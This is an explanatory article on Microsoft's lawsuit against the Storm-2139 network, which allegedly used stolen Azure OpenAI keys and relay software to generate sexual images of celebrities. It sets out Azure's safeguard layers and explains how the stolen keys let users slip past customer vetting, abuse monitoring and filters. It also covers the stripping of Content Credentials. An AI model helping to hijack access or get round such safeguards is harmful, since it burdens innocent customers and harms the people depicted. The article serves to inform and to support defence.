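# Steven Masada and Microsoft's Use of Lawsuits to Deter Generative AI Misuse

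## Steven Masada's posts and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

Steven Masada is a lawyer who leads Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), which brings civil suits against cybercriminals and works with police. In early 2025 he published two posts on a company blog about a lawsuit in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Microsoft had sued people in several countries, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to make sexual images of celebrities with Microsoft's AI services. Masada announced the case on 10 January 2025 in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. The second post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, followed on 27 February. It introduced Microsoft's name for the network, Storm-2139, and identified four defendants. By then the court had granted preliminary orders but had not ruled on whether the accusations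 were true. Statements below about what the defendants did are Microsoft's allegations.

### Masada and the Digital Crimes Unit

According to the fullest biography, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Steven Masada*, Masada clerked at a federal appeals court and worked as a commercial litigator before spending more than twelve years at the US Department of Justice as a prosecutor in Seattle. He handled cybercrime and online fraud there, and eventually led the office's cybercrime and intellectual property team. At Microsoft he first advised on government surveillance and lawful access to data. He signed the January post as assistant general counsel, and the Council of Europe's *Steven Masada* also calls him "director" of the DCU. In June 2025 he told a live audience in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *A Peek Inside Microsoft’s Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025),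 "I run the Digital Crimes Unit at Microsoft."

He told the same audience that the unit had about 30 investigators, lawyers, analysts and business staff, and that it had filed 31 legal actions since 2010. The unit usually asks a court for control of the web addresses a criminal group depends on, then redirects their traffic to machines that Microsoft runs. The group loses its infrastructure, and Microsoft gets a record of who was connecting to it, which investigators can use to trace more of the network or pass to police. In some cases the unit also asks the court to appoint a monitor it can return to when the group rebuilds. Masada believes that other companies sue too, but mostly over abuse of their own marketplaces or brands, and that his unit has a wider brief.

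Most of the operations on Microsoft's published timeline for the DCU concern networks of infected computers, phishing services and state espionage. In *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service*, Woollacott (2026) reported that a recent action against EvilTokens, a phishing service, had led to the seizure of 50 websites and the arrest of two men in the UK. The Storm-2139 case differed because the attack was on Microsoft's own AI product and the harm came from what people made with it. In a May 2025 feature, Microsoft called the suit its first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content.

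### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

When a company builds software on a cloud AI service, each request from the software must include proof that it comes from a paying customer. The proof is usually an API key, a secret string of characters. (API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which one piece of software uses another.) The keys at issue here gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, the Microsoft cloud service through which customers used OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes each key as 52 random letters and numbers. A key that long is practically impossible to guess, but someone who copies one can, with a few other account details, send requests that appear to come from the customer, who is then charged for them.

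Keys can leak when a programmer writes one into source code, forgets about it, and publishes the code. Jeremy Dallman of Microsoft's threat intelligence team, who appeared alongside Masada on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, said that many of the keys in this case had spread this way on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as people copied and pasted the same lines. In both blog posts, Microsoft said without qualification that the credentials came from public sources, but in court it said it did not know precisely how the defendants had obtained all of the keys. It alleged systematic theft from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and added in a footnote that at least one defendant had a history on a website that traffics in breached data. Some of the keys may therefore have come from break-ins rather than carelessness.

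Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, published on 6 May 2024 by the security company Sysdig, described intruders who had stolen cloud credentials and used them to target ten hosted large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots. The intruders meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account owner paid the bill. Less than three months later, Microsoft found the misuse that led to its lawsuit. Sysdig's Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, defines the term as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials or exposed access points, and traces how the practice grew into a resale trade whose sellers advertise on messaging apps and accept PayPal and cryptocurrency.

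Neither of Masada's posts uses the word "LLMjacking". The security press applied it, as in Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. The term describes the theft and resale of access well but the technology only loosely, since the lawsuit is mainly about images, not text.

In Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), investigators from its security arm Mandiant put victims' losses from hijacked LLM access in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported that charges in some of those cases passed $100,000 in a single day. Those figures come from cases other than Storm-2139. In the Storm-2139 lawsuit, Microsoft alleged that the defendants had run down customers' account balances but gave no total. It put its own loss at more than $5,000, but that is the minimum the federal computer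 fraud statute requires, so it is little guide to the actual amount.

### Creators, providers and users

In the second post, Microsoft divided the network into three groups. Creators built the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often with different tiers of service and payment. Users ran the tools to make the images, many of them sexual and many of celebrities.

Users received instructions and a program with a simple form for describing the image they wanted. The program sent each request to a provider's relay server, which forwarded it to the Azure OpenAI Service under a stolen key, so that it appeared to come from a legitimate customer. If the safeguards did not stop the request, the service generated the image, and the relay stored a copy and sent the result back to the user. The user paid the provider, and the customer whose key had been stolen paid Microsoft.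 Microsoft alleged that the defendants knew this and had devised the scheme partly to avoid buying licences and usage themselves. Because the customer paid for the usage, a provider could make a profit at nearly any price.

It is unclear how much money changed hands or how creators and providers shared it. Masada said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the members were all financially motivated. But the user-side program was free to anyone who visited its web page, which suggests that buyers were paying for the working keys behind it. The only figure for the number of customers comes from an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, reproduced in the second post, whose sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft believed that several such emails came from members trying to shift blame onto one another, so the figure should be treated as an unverified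 accusation.

In the amended complaint Microsoft sorted people a little differently, into six alleged providers of infrastructure and seven alleged end users. Four of the six are the named defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A fifth appears to live in Austria. The sixth lives in Illinois, and Microsoft dropped its claims against that person, while keeping the right to bring them again, because a criminal case might run in parallel. Of the seven users, four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without consent. The other three, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, are there for getting in: Microsoft did not find that they had made anything that broke its terms. (The May 2025 feature from Microsoft has ten users, not seven, and does not explain the difference.)

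Microsoft called the four named defendants the "primary developers" of the tools, but the diagram accompanying its post lists only the defendant in Hong Kong as a creator, alongside an unnamed person in the United States. It lists the other three as providers. The complaint, however, ties the defendant in Iran to the source code of the users' program. Either the roles overlapped or Microsoft used the labels loosely. The network's activity was also not limited to Microsoft's services. According to Microsoft, the defendant in Hong Kong kept a version of the relay software for Google's cloud, along with what looked like stolen Google credentials.

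### From July 2024 to February 2025

By Microsoft's account, the case began on a Friday afternoon in July 2024, when Phillip Misner, who heads the company's AI incident response team, learned that someone had stolen a customer's key and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key. More stolen keys then turned up on an anonymous message board known for hateful material, and the team escalated the matter into a company-wide response. The earliest acts that Microsoft dated in court were on Friday 26 July. It alleged that the group kept using the stolen keys until at least 17 September and would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. It also alleged that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025, so cancelling those keys evidently did not end it.

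On 19 December 2024 Microsoft filed its complaint under seal, which kept it from the public and the defendants. Microsoft had identified websites, stolen keys and code, but it sued all ten defendants as "John Does", the placeholder American courts allow when a plaintiff does not know a defendant's name. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the company believed at least three were providers living outside the United States and the rest were users. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on and gather evidence from companies that hosted the group's infrastructure.

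The case became public in January. The law firm Akin places the unsealing in the middle of the month in *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), but Masada referred to filings "unsealed today" in his post of 10 January. On 27 February, Microsoft filed the amended complaint with the four names and published the second post.

### What the two posts say

The January post is short and fairly general. Masada wrote that a "foreign-based" group had built software to exploit exposed credentials, entered customers' accounts, altered what the AI services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. He said Microsoft had revoked the access and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the company could use the seized website to gather evidence about the people behind the operation, learn how they made money, and find more of their infrastructure.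 He also told other would-be abusers that Microsoft would not tolerate "the weaponization of our AI technology". The post did not identify any defendant or mention celebrities, and CyberScoop observed that neither it nor the original complaint disclosed what the images showed.

Most of that is in the second post. Microsoft now said the content included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities, but it withheld the celebrities' names and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings. It set out the three roles and named the four defendants. It also revised the earlier description of a foreign group, saying investigators had identified two people in the United States, in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals, which are reports asking the authorities to consider charges,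 for agencies in the US and abroad. The same day, Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported the defendants' names and the planned referrals to a general readership.

In January, Masada had presented the suit mainly as a way to disrupt the group and learn about it, and had used the word "deter" only to describe the DCU's work over nearly two decades. In February, Microsoft listed deterring others among its reasons for suing, along with stopping the defendants and dismantling their operation. After the seizure and the unsealing, members of the network had speculated online about who the John Does were, blamed one another, and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft took this reaction as a sign of "a powerful deterrent impact" among the members, and said it hoped to set a precedent.

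Together, the posts describe a four-part approach. Microsoft builds safeguards into its AI services and tightens them when someone bypasses them. It says nothing about the people depicted in the images, so that the lawsuit does not add to the harm. It refers suspects to police and prosecutors, who alone can bring criminal charges. It also sues the people it can identify, publicly and by name, hoping to deter them and others from further abuse.

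## Safeguards, withheld names and criminal referrals

The safeguards are the only one of the four parts of Microsoft's approach that can stop a particular image while someone is trying to make it. Masada wrote in January that they work at the "model, platform, and application levels", but did not explain the phrase. The amended complaint describes the measures in detail without sorting them by level, though most are easy to assign to one.

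### From the model to the customer's software

OpenAI built the model-level safeguards into DALL-E, so they apply to everyone who uses the model. Citing OpenAI's website, Microsoft wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had removed the most explicit content from DALL-E's training data and had tried to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people, including public figures.

Most of the measures in the complaint apply at the platform level, which is the Azure service through which customers reach the model. Microsoft sets eligibility criteria for the Azure OpenAI Service. Customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details, and accept an agreement that forbids them to rent out the service or work around its technical limits. They must also follow a code of conduct that bans all erotic and pornographic content, so the sexual images in this case would have broken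 it even if the people in them had consented.

Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, then check both the customer's prompt and the AI model's output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the severity of what they find as safe, low, medium or high. If the prompt fails, the customer gets an error message. If the output fails, the service withholds some or all of it. By default, the Azure version of DALL-E also rewrites every prompt before making the image, partly to reduce the risks of depicting public figures. Customers can adjust some filter settings, but only those with Microsoft's approval have full control.

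The filters check each request individually, while a separate abuse monitoring system looks for patterns across many requests. Classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content, and algorithms examine how often such content appears in a customer's requests and how severe it is. Authorised Microsoft employees may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the software's classification. Once they have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this monitoring, but customers with sensitive data can apply to have it modified or turned off.

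The application level is the software that customers build on the service. Microsoft does not write that software, so it relies on the code of conduct, which requires customers to provide human oversight, limit inputs and outputs, and watch for fraudulent users. A company that offers a greeting-card designer, for example, should make it hard to use the program for anything else.

### What a stolen key gets past

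Many of these measures depend on Microsoft knowing who its customer is. A thief with a working key can use the service as that customer without applying for access, giving a name or agreeing to the code of conduct. Microsoft may have vetted the company in Pennsylvania or New Jersey that owned the key, but not the person typing the prompt. The defendants' program also replaced the customer's own software, so any limits the customer had built in at the application level no longer applied.

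Abuse monitoring still works when a thief uses a customer's key, but it records the misuse under the customer's account. The innocent customer gets the warning email and loses access if the account is suspended. The email may well be how the customer learns of the theft, but by then the images exist. The threat of suspension also deters a thief much less than a paying customer. A paying customer who keeps testing the filters risks losing their own account, while a thief loses only the stolen key and can switch to another.

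The model's own limits and the content filters do not depend on identity in the same way. They still applied to the defendants, but Microsoft alleged that the defendants circumvented them too and generated thousands of harmful images. If the owner of a stolen key had permission to use looser filters, the thief could presumably use them as well, though Microsoft did not allege that this happened.

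As another safeguard, Microsoft attaches a record of origin, called Content Credentials, to images made with its AI. In the May 2025 feature, Microsoft said these records had helped investigators establish where many of the images came from. According to the complaint, the defendants' system could strip the records out, so they are more useful for tracing unaltered copies than images in circulation.

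### New keys and the objection to keys

In January, Masada gave no details of how Microsoft had strengthened its safeguards. By May, Microsoft said it had dealt with the methods used to get past its filters and helped the affected customers improve their security.

The most specific account is in an undated set of slides hosted by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Under the heading "Microsoft remediation", the slides list 379 compromised keys that the company replaced, notifications to the affected customers, new alerts in Microsoft Defender, its security software, and additional internal systems for detecting fraud. Neither blog post gives the number of keys, and 379 suggests a much larger theft than the phrase "multiple customers" in the complaint. But the slides don't name an author, so the figure has less authority than a statement to a court.

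Replacing a key locks out anyone who has copied it but does not prevent further thefts. Microsoft argued to the court that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more customer credentials.

The complaint describes two ways to log in to the Azure OpenAI Service: an API key, or a token from Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity and permissions system. Microsoft stated that keys are the default for most Azure services and quoted its advice that customers running live products should switch to Entra ID or, if they keep using keys, monitor who has access to them and replace them regularly. One could fairly object that a company should not make the riskier method the default and then blame customers for using it.

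Microsoft argues in the complaint that keys provide "a significant measure of security" as long as customers look after them, as with any lock. It tells customers to check code for live keys before publishing it and not to store keys unencrypted. (One piece of the quoted advice refers to "your search service", so Microsoft seems to have borrowed it from another product's guidance.) In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Patrick Tiquet of the security company Keeper Security similarly said the case showed the need for "robust credential hygiene and continuous monitoring".

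The objection has some merit, and Microsoft seems to have accepted part of it. The slides hosted by NCSL list a new requirement for API key management in the "SDL", the company's rules for secure software development. A safer default might have kept many of these intruders out, but it would not have stopped a paying customer from finding the same ways around the filters.

### The people in the images

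In the February post, Microsoft said it did not name the celebrities because it wanted to keep their identities private, and that it left the images and prompts out of its court filings "to prevent the further circulation of harmful content". Court filings are generally public, and a famous name in one would have led people to look for the pictures. A prompt may identify the person and show others how to make the same image. Claims Journal also reported that Microsoft had declined to name the celebrities.

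In the May feature, Microsoft said its team had told "known victims" about the images and the lawsuit. It did not say how many people it had told or whether any of them were private individuals. There is good reason not to give the images more publicity, because, as Courtney Gregoire, the company's chief digital safety officer, said in the same feature, trying to get an image out of circulation often takes over victims' lives.

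Outsiders can't check Microsoft's account of the harm, and the company's descriptions are not quite consistent. The complaint refers to thousands of harmful images and singles out intimate images of celebrities. The May feature adds women and people of colour to those depicted and describes many of the images as violent or hateful as well as sexual. According to the slides hosted by NCSL, children were among the groups targeted, and Microsoft reported images and prompts to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Neither the complaint nor either blog post alleges that any image showed a child. Either some images did, and the case is considerably more serious than the public account suggests, or none did and the slides are misleading.

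Privacy justifies withholding the names and pictures, but it does not explain the lack of basic figures. Microsoft could have said, without identifying anyone, how many people the images depicted, how many images were sexual, and how many the users had posted publicly. It could also show samples to the judge under seal, as it did with the original complaint.

Microsoft has little legal reason to name the people in the pictures, because its claims hardly depend on who they were. The claims concern unauthorised access to its computers, circumvention of the protections on its software, misuse of its trademark, racketeering, and interference with its customers' contracts. Microsoft is the injured party in each, so it could win the whole case without the court deciding how much the images harmed the people in them.

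Microsoft disclosed far more about the four defendants it named, publishing their full names, online aliases and countries. It also published a screenshot of what it said was the LinkedIn profile of the defendant in Iran, showing his college and course. In the same post, the company warned that the network's posting of Microsoft lawyers' details could lead to identity theft or harassment.

The two cases differ because plaintiffs ordinarily name the people they sue, and a defendant can answer in court. But a lawsuit does not require a screenshot of someone's social media profile, and the post went up before the court had ruled on any of the accusations. If Microsoft had matched an alias to the wrong person, that person would have struggled to undo the damage. Microsoft accepted this risk partly because it wanted the names to deter others.

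### The suspects in Illinois and Florida

Microsoft was more cautious with its two American suspects because of possible criminal investigations. It named neither, and said in the complaint that it had dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect to avoid "potential entanglements" between civil and criminal proceedings.

Overlapping civil and criminal cases are a familiar problem in American law. A civil defendant can refuse to answer questions when the answers might be incriminating, which slows the case down. Civil suits also let each side demand documents and testimony from the other, so a suspect could use one to learn what investigators know. Judges sometimes pause the civil case until the criminal one is over. Microsoft avoided these difficulties by dismissing the claims "without prejudice", which allowed it to bring them again.

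However, the anonymity is weak. The paragraph that explains the dismissal also gives the suspect's state and the web address of a code repository for the relay software, and the address contains an account name. Microsoft alleged only that the suspect had access to the tool, but readers could easily assume, rightly or wrongly, that the account was the suspect's. Later in the complaint, Microsoft still lists the suspect, unnamed, as a member of the alleged criminal enterprise in its racketeering claim. Someone who is no longer a defendant has no ordinary opportunity to contest that in the case. The Florida suspect is better protected because the complaint does not mention Florida.

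### Referrals, but no known prosecution

In February 2025 Microsoft said it was "preparing" criminal referrals, although the press report archived by the AI Incident Database said it had already made them. By May, Microsoft was saying that investigators "are referring" people in the United States and elsewhere. It has not named the agencies receiving the referrals.

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone being arrested, charged or convicted for taking part in Storm-2139. The clearest sign is Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the DCU's operations with entries up to June 2026. In the entry for Storm-2139, also called FizzDogg, Microsoft reports the seizure of the group's web addresses and the loss of its revenue, but no arrests. It does report criminal outcomes for other operations. Its action against the phishing service RaccoonO365 in September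 2025 led to arrests in Nigeria that December. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison, about 15 months after Microsoft acted against them.

The EvilTokens case moved even faster. According to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), London's Metropolitan Police said that Microsoft had reported the service to them in August, and the two arrests followed in September. The police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft declined to name the men, although it had named the four Storm-2139 defendants, none of whom was known to be under arrest.

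The lack of public news about the Storm-2139 referrals does not prove that the authorities turned them down, because investigations can take years and American prosecutors can keep charges sealed until they make an arrest. Location is probably also an obstacle, since the United States has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam and suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. But the Nigerian and Egyptian cases show that authorities can pursue suspects in their home countries. Microsoft also placed other alleged members of the network in Britain, Austria and the United States, where location is less of an obstacle.

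### The law on the images themselves

Prosecutors could charge the theft under existing law. Microsoft argued in its complaint that the defendants had committed wire fraud and access device fraud, which are both federal crimes. Those offences concern deception and stolen credentials, so they would apply in much the same way if the defendants had used the keys to make harmless images.

Microsoft also wanted changes to the criminal law. In January Masada called for laws to give the authorities the "necessary tools" to deal with abusive AI, and pointed to a company report with recommendations for protecting the public, especially women and children. In the February post, Microsoft mentioned a white paper for American policymakers on modernising criminal law. Microsoft did not specify in either post which offences it wanted to create or amend.

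On 19 May 2025, less than three months after the second post, the president signed a federal law on intimate images. The act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal provisions took effect at once. The maximum prison sentence is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025), a summary by Orrick, the law firm that represented Microsoft against Storm-2139. Online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Mondaq reports that this duty became enforceable on 19 May 2026.

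The act probably adds little to the case against Storm-2139. Most of the conduct for which Microsoft gave dates took place between July and September 2024, before the act became law, and the US Constitution bars Congress from punishing acts that were not crimes at the time. The act also targets publishing images, whereas Microsoft's allegations are mainly about making them. A user who generated an image and kept it private would not have committed the publication offence.

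Prosecutors have begun to use the act in other cases. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*, officials said they believed an Ohio man who had used AI tools to harass numerous victims was the first person convicted under it. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that he was sentenced to 15 years, but he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is a poor guide to what the new offence would bring on its own. He had contacted his victims directly, by phone and text message, and he lived within the court's jurisdiction. But experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions were becoming more difficult.

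People depicted in the images may find it hard to sue for themselves. The act gives them no express right to do so, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General. A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over real intimate images shared without their consent, but whether it also covers deepfakes is unsettled.

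## The argument that a lawsuit deters

No prosecution is publicly known, so any deterrence so far must have come from the civil suit. Microsoft states on its *Digital Crimes Unit* page that cybercrime "can be deterred" by quickly disrupting the infrastructure criminals use, as well as by the threat of arrest. But evidence that criminals were disrupted does not show that they were deterred.

### Disruption, identification and deterrence

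Disruption takes away the means of abuse, such as a stolen key that Microsoft cancels or a website it takes over. The people using them cannot carry on as before, whatever they think of the risks. Identification means finding out who those people are. Deterrence means that people who could still abuse the service choose not to because they fear the consequences. It may affect the people Microsoft sued or others who hear about the case.

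In practice the three overlap. A threat to sue is more credible once Microsoft has shown that it can find people, and repeated disruption can make a business so costly that its owner gives up. In an interview published by Microsoft (2025), Richard Boscovich, who leads the DCU's litigation, described using disruption against state-backed hackers to force them to harden their infrastructure, which makes their operations more expensive. Although this could also be called deterrence, a reseller who quits because keys are scarce may return when they become plentiful. Fear of a lawsuit would still give that reseller a reason to stay away.

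### What the court orders did

Microsoft filed its complaint under seal so that the defendants could not prepare for the seizure. Boscovich said in the interview that if the people behind a malicious website get notice, "they'll just move everything off the domain". For this reason, an American court can act in an emergency after hearing only the plaintiff. Secrecy helped Microsoft disrupt the operation and protect evidence, but a lawsuit cannot deter people who do not know about it. Any deterrent effect could not have begun before the seizure, and more likely began on 10 January 2025, when the filings became public.

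The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. To get the injunction, Microsoft had to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. In granting it, the court took only a provisional view of the evidence.

Grande (2025) reported the website seizure in *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* on the day the filings became public. Boscovich traces the legal idea to asset forfeiture, comparing a registered web domain to leased property that a court can take away from someone who uses it maliciously. A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company could now redirect the site's traffic to a DCU "sinkhole", which the unit usually uses to record who connects. The seizure therefore served to identify users as well as to disrupt the site.

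It did not remove the software, however. In its requests to the court, Microsoft named only one domain, a relay address that is spelled two ways in the complaint. Anyone with a copy of the relay software and a working key could set up another relay. The amended complaint, filed two months after the original, refers in the present tense to a version of the software on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If the code was still there, Microsoft may have left it up to gather evidence, but it did not say why.

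The court also granted Microsoft expedited discovery. Discovery, the stage for demanding documents and testimony, normally starts only after the two sides have met to plan it, which was impossible while Microsoft's opponents were unknown. The relay held plenty of evidence because it logged users' prompts and kept their images. By 27 February, ten weeks after first going to court, Microsoft had identified four people by name and found three more users. It credited "investigation and discovery" for the names, which are the suit's clearest success.

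Naming the four in public was the step aimed most directly at deterrence. In the May 2025 feature, Microsoft called it part of a public strategy to deter other abusers. The threat of being named is probably strongest for people Microsoft has not yet named, because the four defendants have already lost their anonymity. But in the amended complaint Microsoft identified the seven alleged users only by alias or country, so someone thinking of buying access would not have seen any buyer named.

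### Seven claims and a court in Virginia

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case, before Judge Michael Nachmanoff, as a trademark matter, though trademark is only one of seven claims. Microsoft did not bring every claim against every defendant.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Defendants accused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | They entered Microsoft's computers without authorisation and caused damage and loss | All except the one in Hong Kong |
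| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | They got around the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software | All except the one in Hong Kong |
| DMCA, trafficking | They supplied tools and services designed to get around those controls | The four named defendants and the one in Austria |
| Lanham Act (trademark) | They made or distributed images whose hidden data gave Microsoft as the source | All except the one in Hong Kong and the three users who made nothing prohibited |
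| Racketeering (RICO) | They ran a joint enterprise through repeated wire fraud and access device fraud | The four named defendants, the one in Austria and four users |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | They interfered with Microsoft's computers | All except the one in Hong Kong |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | They used up customers' funds and so interfered with Microsoft's contracts | All except the one in Hong Kong |

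The trademark claim fits the case awkwardly. Microsoft's own service added the company's name to the images as part of their Content Credentials, so the claim concerns only images from which the defendants had not removed those credentials.

A court also needs jurisdiction over the people it rules against. For someone who lives abroad, that generally requires a deliberate connection with the place where the court sits. Microsoft pointed out that the organisations managing .org and .net addresses are both in Reston, Virginia, and that the defendants had used one address of each kind. It added that the relay saved images to an Amazon computer in the state. Microsoft argued that the defendants, as "sophisticated actors", must have understood that they were relying on services in Virginia. The computer is a better connection than the addresses. The argument about addresses is weak because it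 would apply to nearly everyone in the world with a .org website.

As a fallback, Microsoft cited a federal rule for foreign defendants who lack sufficient ties to any one state. The rule lets a court count their ties to the United States as a whole, and the defendants had allegedly used services from the American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare. This argument looks safer, but the rule covers only the five of the seven claims that fall under federal law.

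Suing in Virginia also has a practical advantage, because a court there can give orders directly to the organisations that manage .org and .net addresses. Microsoft could therefore take over a website even if no defendant appeared in court. If the defendants never respond, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, as it warned unnamed defendants in a later suit. It won such a judgment, with a permanent injunction, against two John Does in an earlier case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021).

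### What $6.25 million would mean

Only the two copyright claims include enough figures to calculate an award. Microsoft cited statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and alleged at least 2,500 acts. Damages for 2,500 acts would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million on the circumvention claim. Microsoft used the same figures for the trafficking claim, but a court might well refuse to award damages twice for largely the same conduct.

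Microsoft may never ask for these sums. At the end of its complaint, it asked for actual damages and the defendants' profits. Statutory damages are an alternative to actual damages, and the law allows Microsoft to switch to them at any time before final judgment.

The copyright claims also require a copyrighted work behind the controls. Microsoft says that its APIs and the software behind them, including its content filters, are creative works. Its claim is stronger for the software than for the APIs. In the 2021 case between Google and Oracle, the Supreme Court left open whether APIs can be copyrighted and ruled for Google on other grounds, although Boscovich said in the interview that the case had established that they can be.

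Microsoft would find it harder to collect damages than to win them. A Virginia judgment is worth little in Iran, where American courts have no power over bank accounts and local courts are unlikely to help. Collecting in Britain seems easier, but English courts generally will not enforce an American money judgment against someone who was not in the United States when the case began and took no part in it. A defendant in Britain may therefore face less financial risk by ignoring the suit than by defending it. A 1980 British statute also bars English courts from enforcing triple damages, which Microsoft wants on its racketeering claim.

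An unpaid judgment could still be a nuisance. The defendant would have to be careful about keeping money in the United States, and an employer might find the case by searching for the defendant's name. But someone who cannot pay $500,000 would hardly be more frightened by a bill for $6.25 million. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. If that is true here, the fact that Microsoft named four people in ten weeks should worry a reseller more than the damages. Microsoft does not mention a judgment in the entry for the case on its list of DCU operations.

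### What the members' reactions show

The direct evidence for deterrence is how people responded when the suit became public. In his second post, Masada argues roughly that members of Storm-2139 turned on one another and on Microsoft's lawyers because they feared the consequences. In his view, that fear will keep them from further abuse, and other people will see what happened and stay away.

The reactions were quick. Microsoft reproduced an email about the defendant in the United Kingdom that arrived at 8.25 on the morning after the unsealing. It is less clear who was reacting, because the forum posts in the screenshots are anonymous and Microsoft described the senders of some of the emails only as "suspected members". Rivals or onlookers could have written some of the posts and emails.

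Some of it does look like fear. Microsoft saw people speculating about what might happen to them. Someone who gives a plaintiff's lawyer another person's name probably hopes to keep their own name out of the case. Maurice Mason, a DCU investigator, said in the Microsoft feature that as the pressure grew, members "started giving up information on each other".

But people inform on each other for other reasons. The sender of one email accused relay operators of stealing keys and lying about donations, which sounds like a grievance against a competitor or a supplier. The members also may not have been very loyal to each other to begin with, since Microsoft could say only that "at least two" defendants were known associates in its complaint. Another screenshot shows forum users joking about the real first name of the defendant in Iran, and they seem to be enjoying themselves.

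Publishing the lawyers' details is even harder to see as a sign of deterrence. A frightened person might do it to intimidate the other side, but so might someone with little fear of the court. One poster collected the lawyers' photographs, work profiles and contact details, suggested there was enough material to make cards of them, and apparently remarked that they were being watched. If the poster meant that Microsoft was reading the forum, that belief had not discouraged them from posting.

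The reactions are better evidence that the suit helped identify defendants than that it deterred misuse. According to the May feature, the anonymous tips helped investigators name defendants, and the amended complaint then produced more chatter and more evidence.

### Whether the abuse stopped

Fear deters only if it leads people to abuse the service less. Microsoft has not published counts of stolen keys, blocked requests or harmful images from before and after the suit. It could probably produce them, since it monitors the service for abuse and reported a fall of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups after acting against a seller of fake accounts. Even a simple observation, such as several relays closing in the week after the unsealing, would be more persuasive than an argument on a forum.

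The dates in the amended complaint do not support the argument for deterrence. Microsoft states in paragraph 138 that replacing the stolen keys ended their use after September 2024, about three months before it sued.

Microsoft alleged in paragraph 140 that the defendants communicated to further the scheme until at least January 2025, but it did not say whether these communications produced any images. The sentence ends with a stray "DATE", apparently a placeholder that the lawyers forgot to replace. The exact day matters because the defendants may not have known about the suit before 10 January. If they continued after that, the publicity had not stopped them.

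The complaint's warning that the defendants would probably resume with new keys is also difficult to reconcile with the powerful deterrent effect Microsoft claimed in a post on 27 February, the day it filed the complaint. If the defendants were only waiting for new keys, Microsoft had disrupted them but had not deterred them. Each statement was useful to Microsoft, since a plaintiff who wants an injunction needs to show that the harm could happen again, and a company announcing a lawsuit wants it to look effective.

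Microsoft replies in the post that "no disruption is complete in one day" and that pursuing such people takes persistence. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected a single seizure to shut down the network. Boscovich similarly said in May that the company would keep monitoring the network and identify more defendants "as needed to stop the abuse". But the reply is about disruption rather than deterrence. If Microsoft counts less abuse as a success and continued abuse as a reason to persist, no outcome could show that the suit had failed to deter.

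The lawsuit can deter outsiders only if they hear about it and believe that Microsoft could find them too. Microsoft quickly named people in four countries, which should help. But the complaint is public, and a careful reader can learn from it which American services to avoid and how the defendants left traces.

Boscovich warned in the May feature that "if anyone abuses our tools, we will go after you", which an outsider could read as applying only to Microsoft's tools. According to the complaint, the defendants in the United Kingdom and Vietnam had versions of the relay software that also worked with several other companies' AI services. Someone scared away from Azure could use the same software on a competitor's service, which would reduce the abuse Microsoft sees without helping the people in the images.

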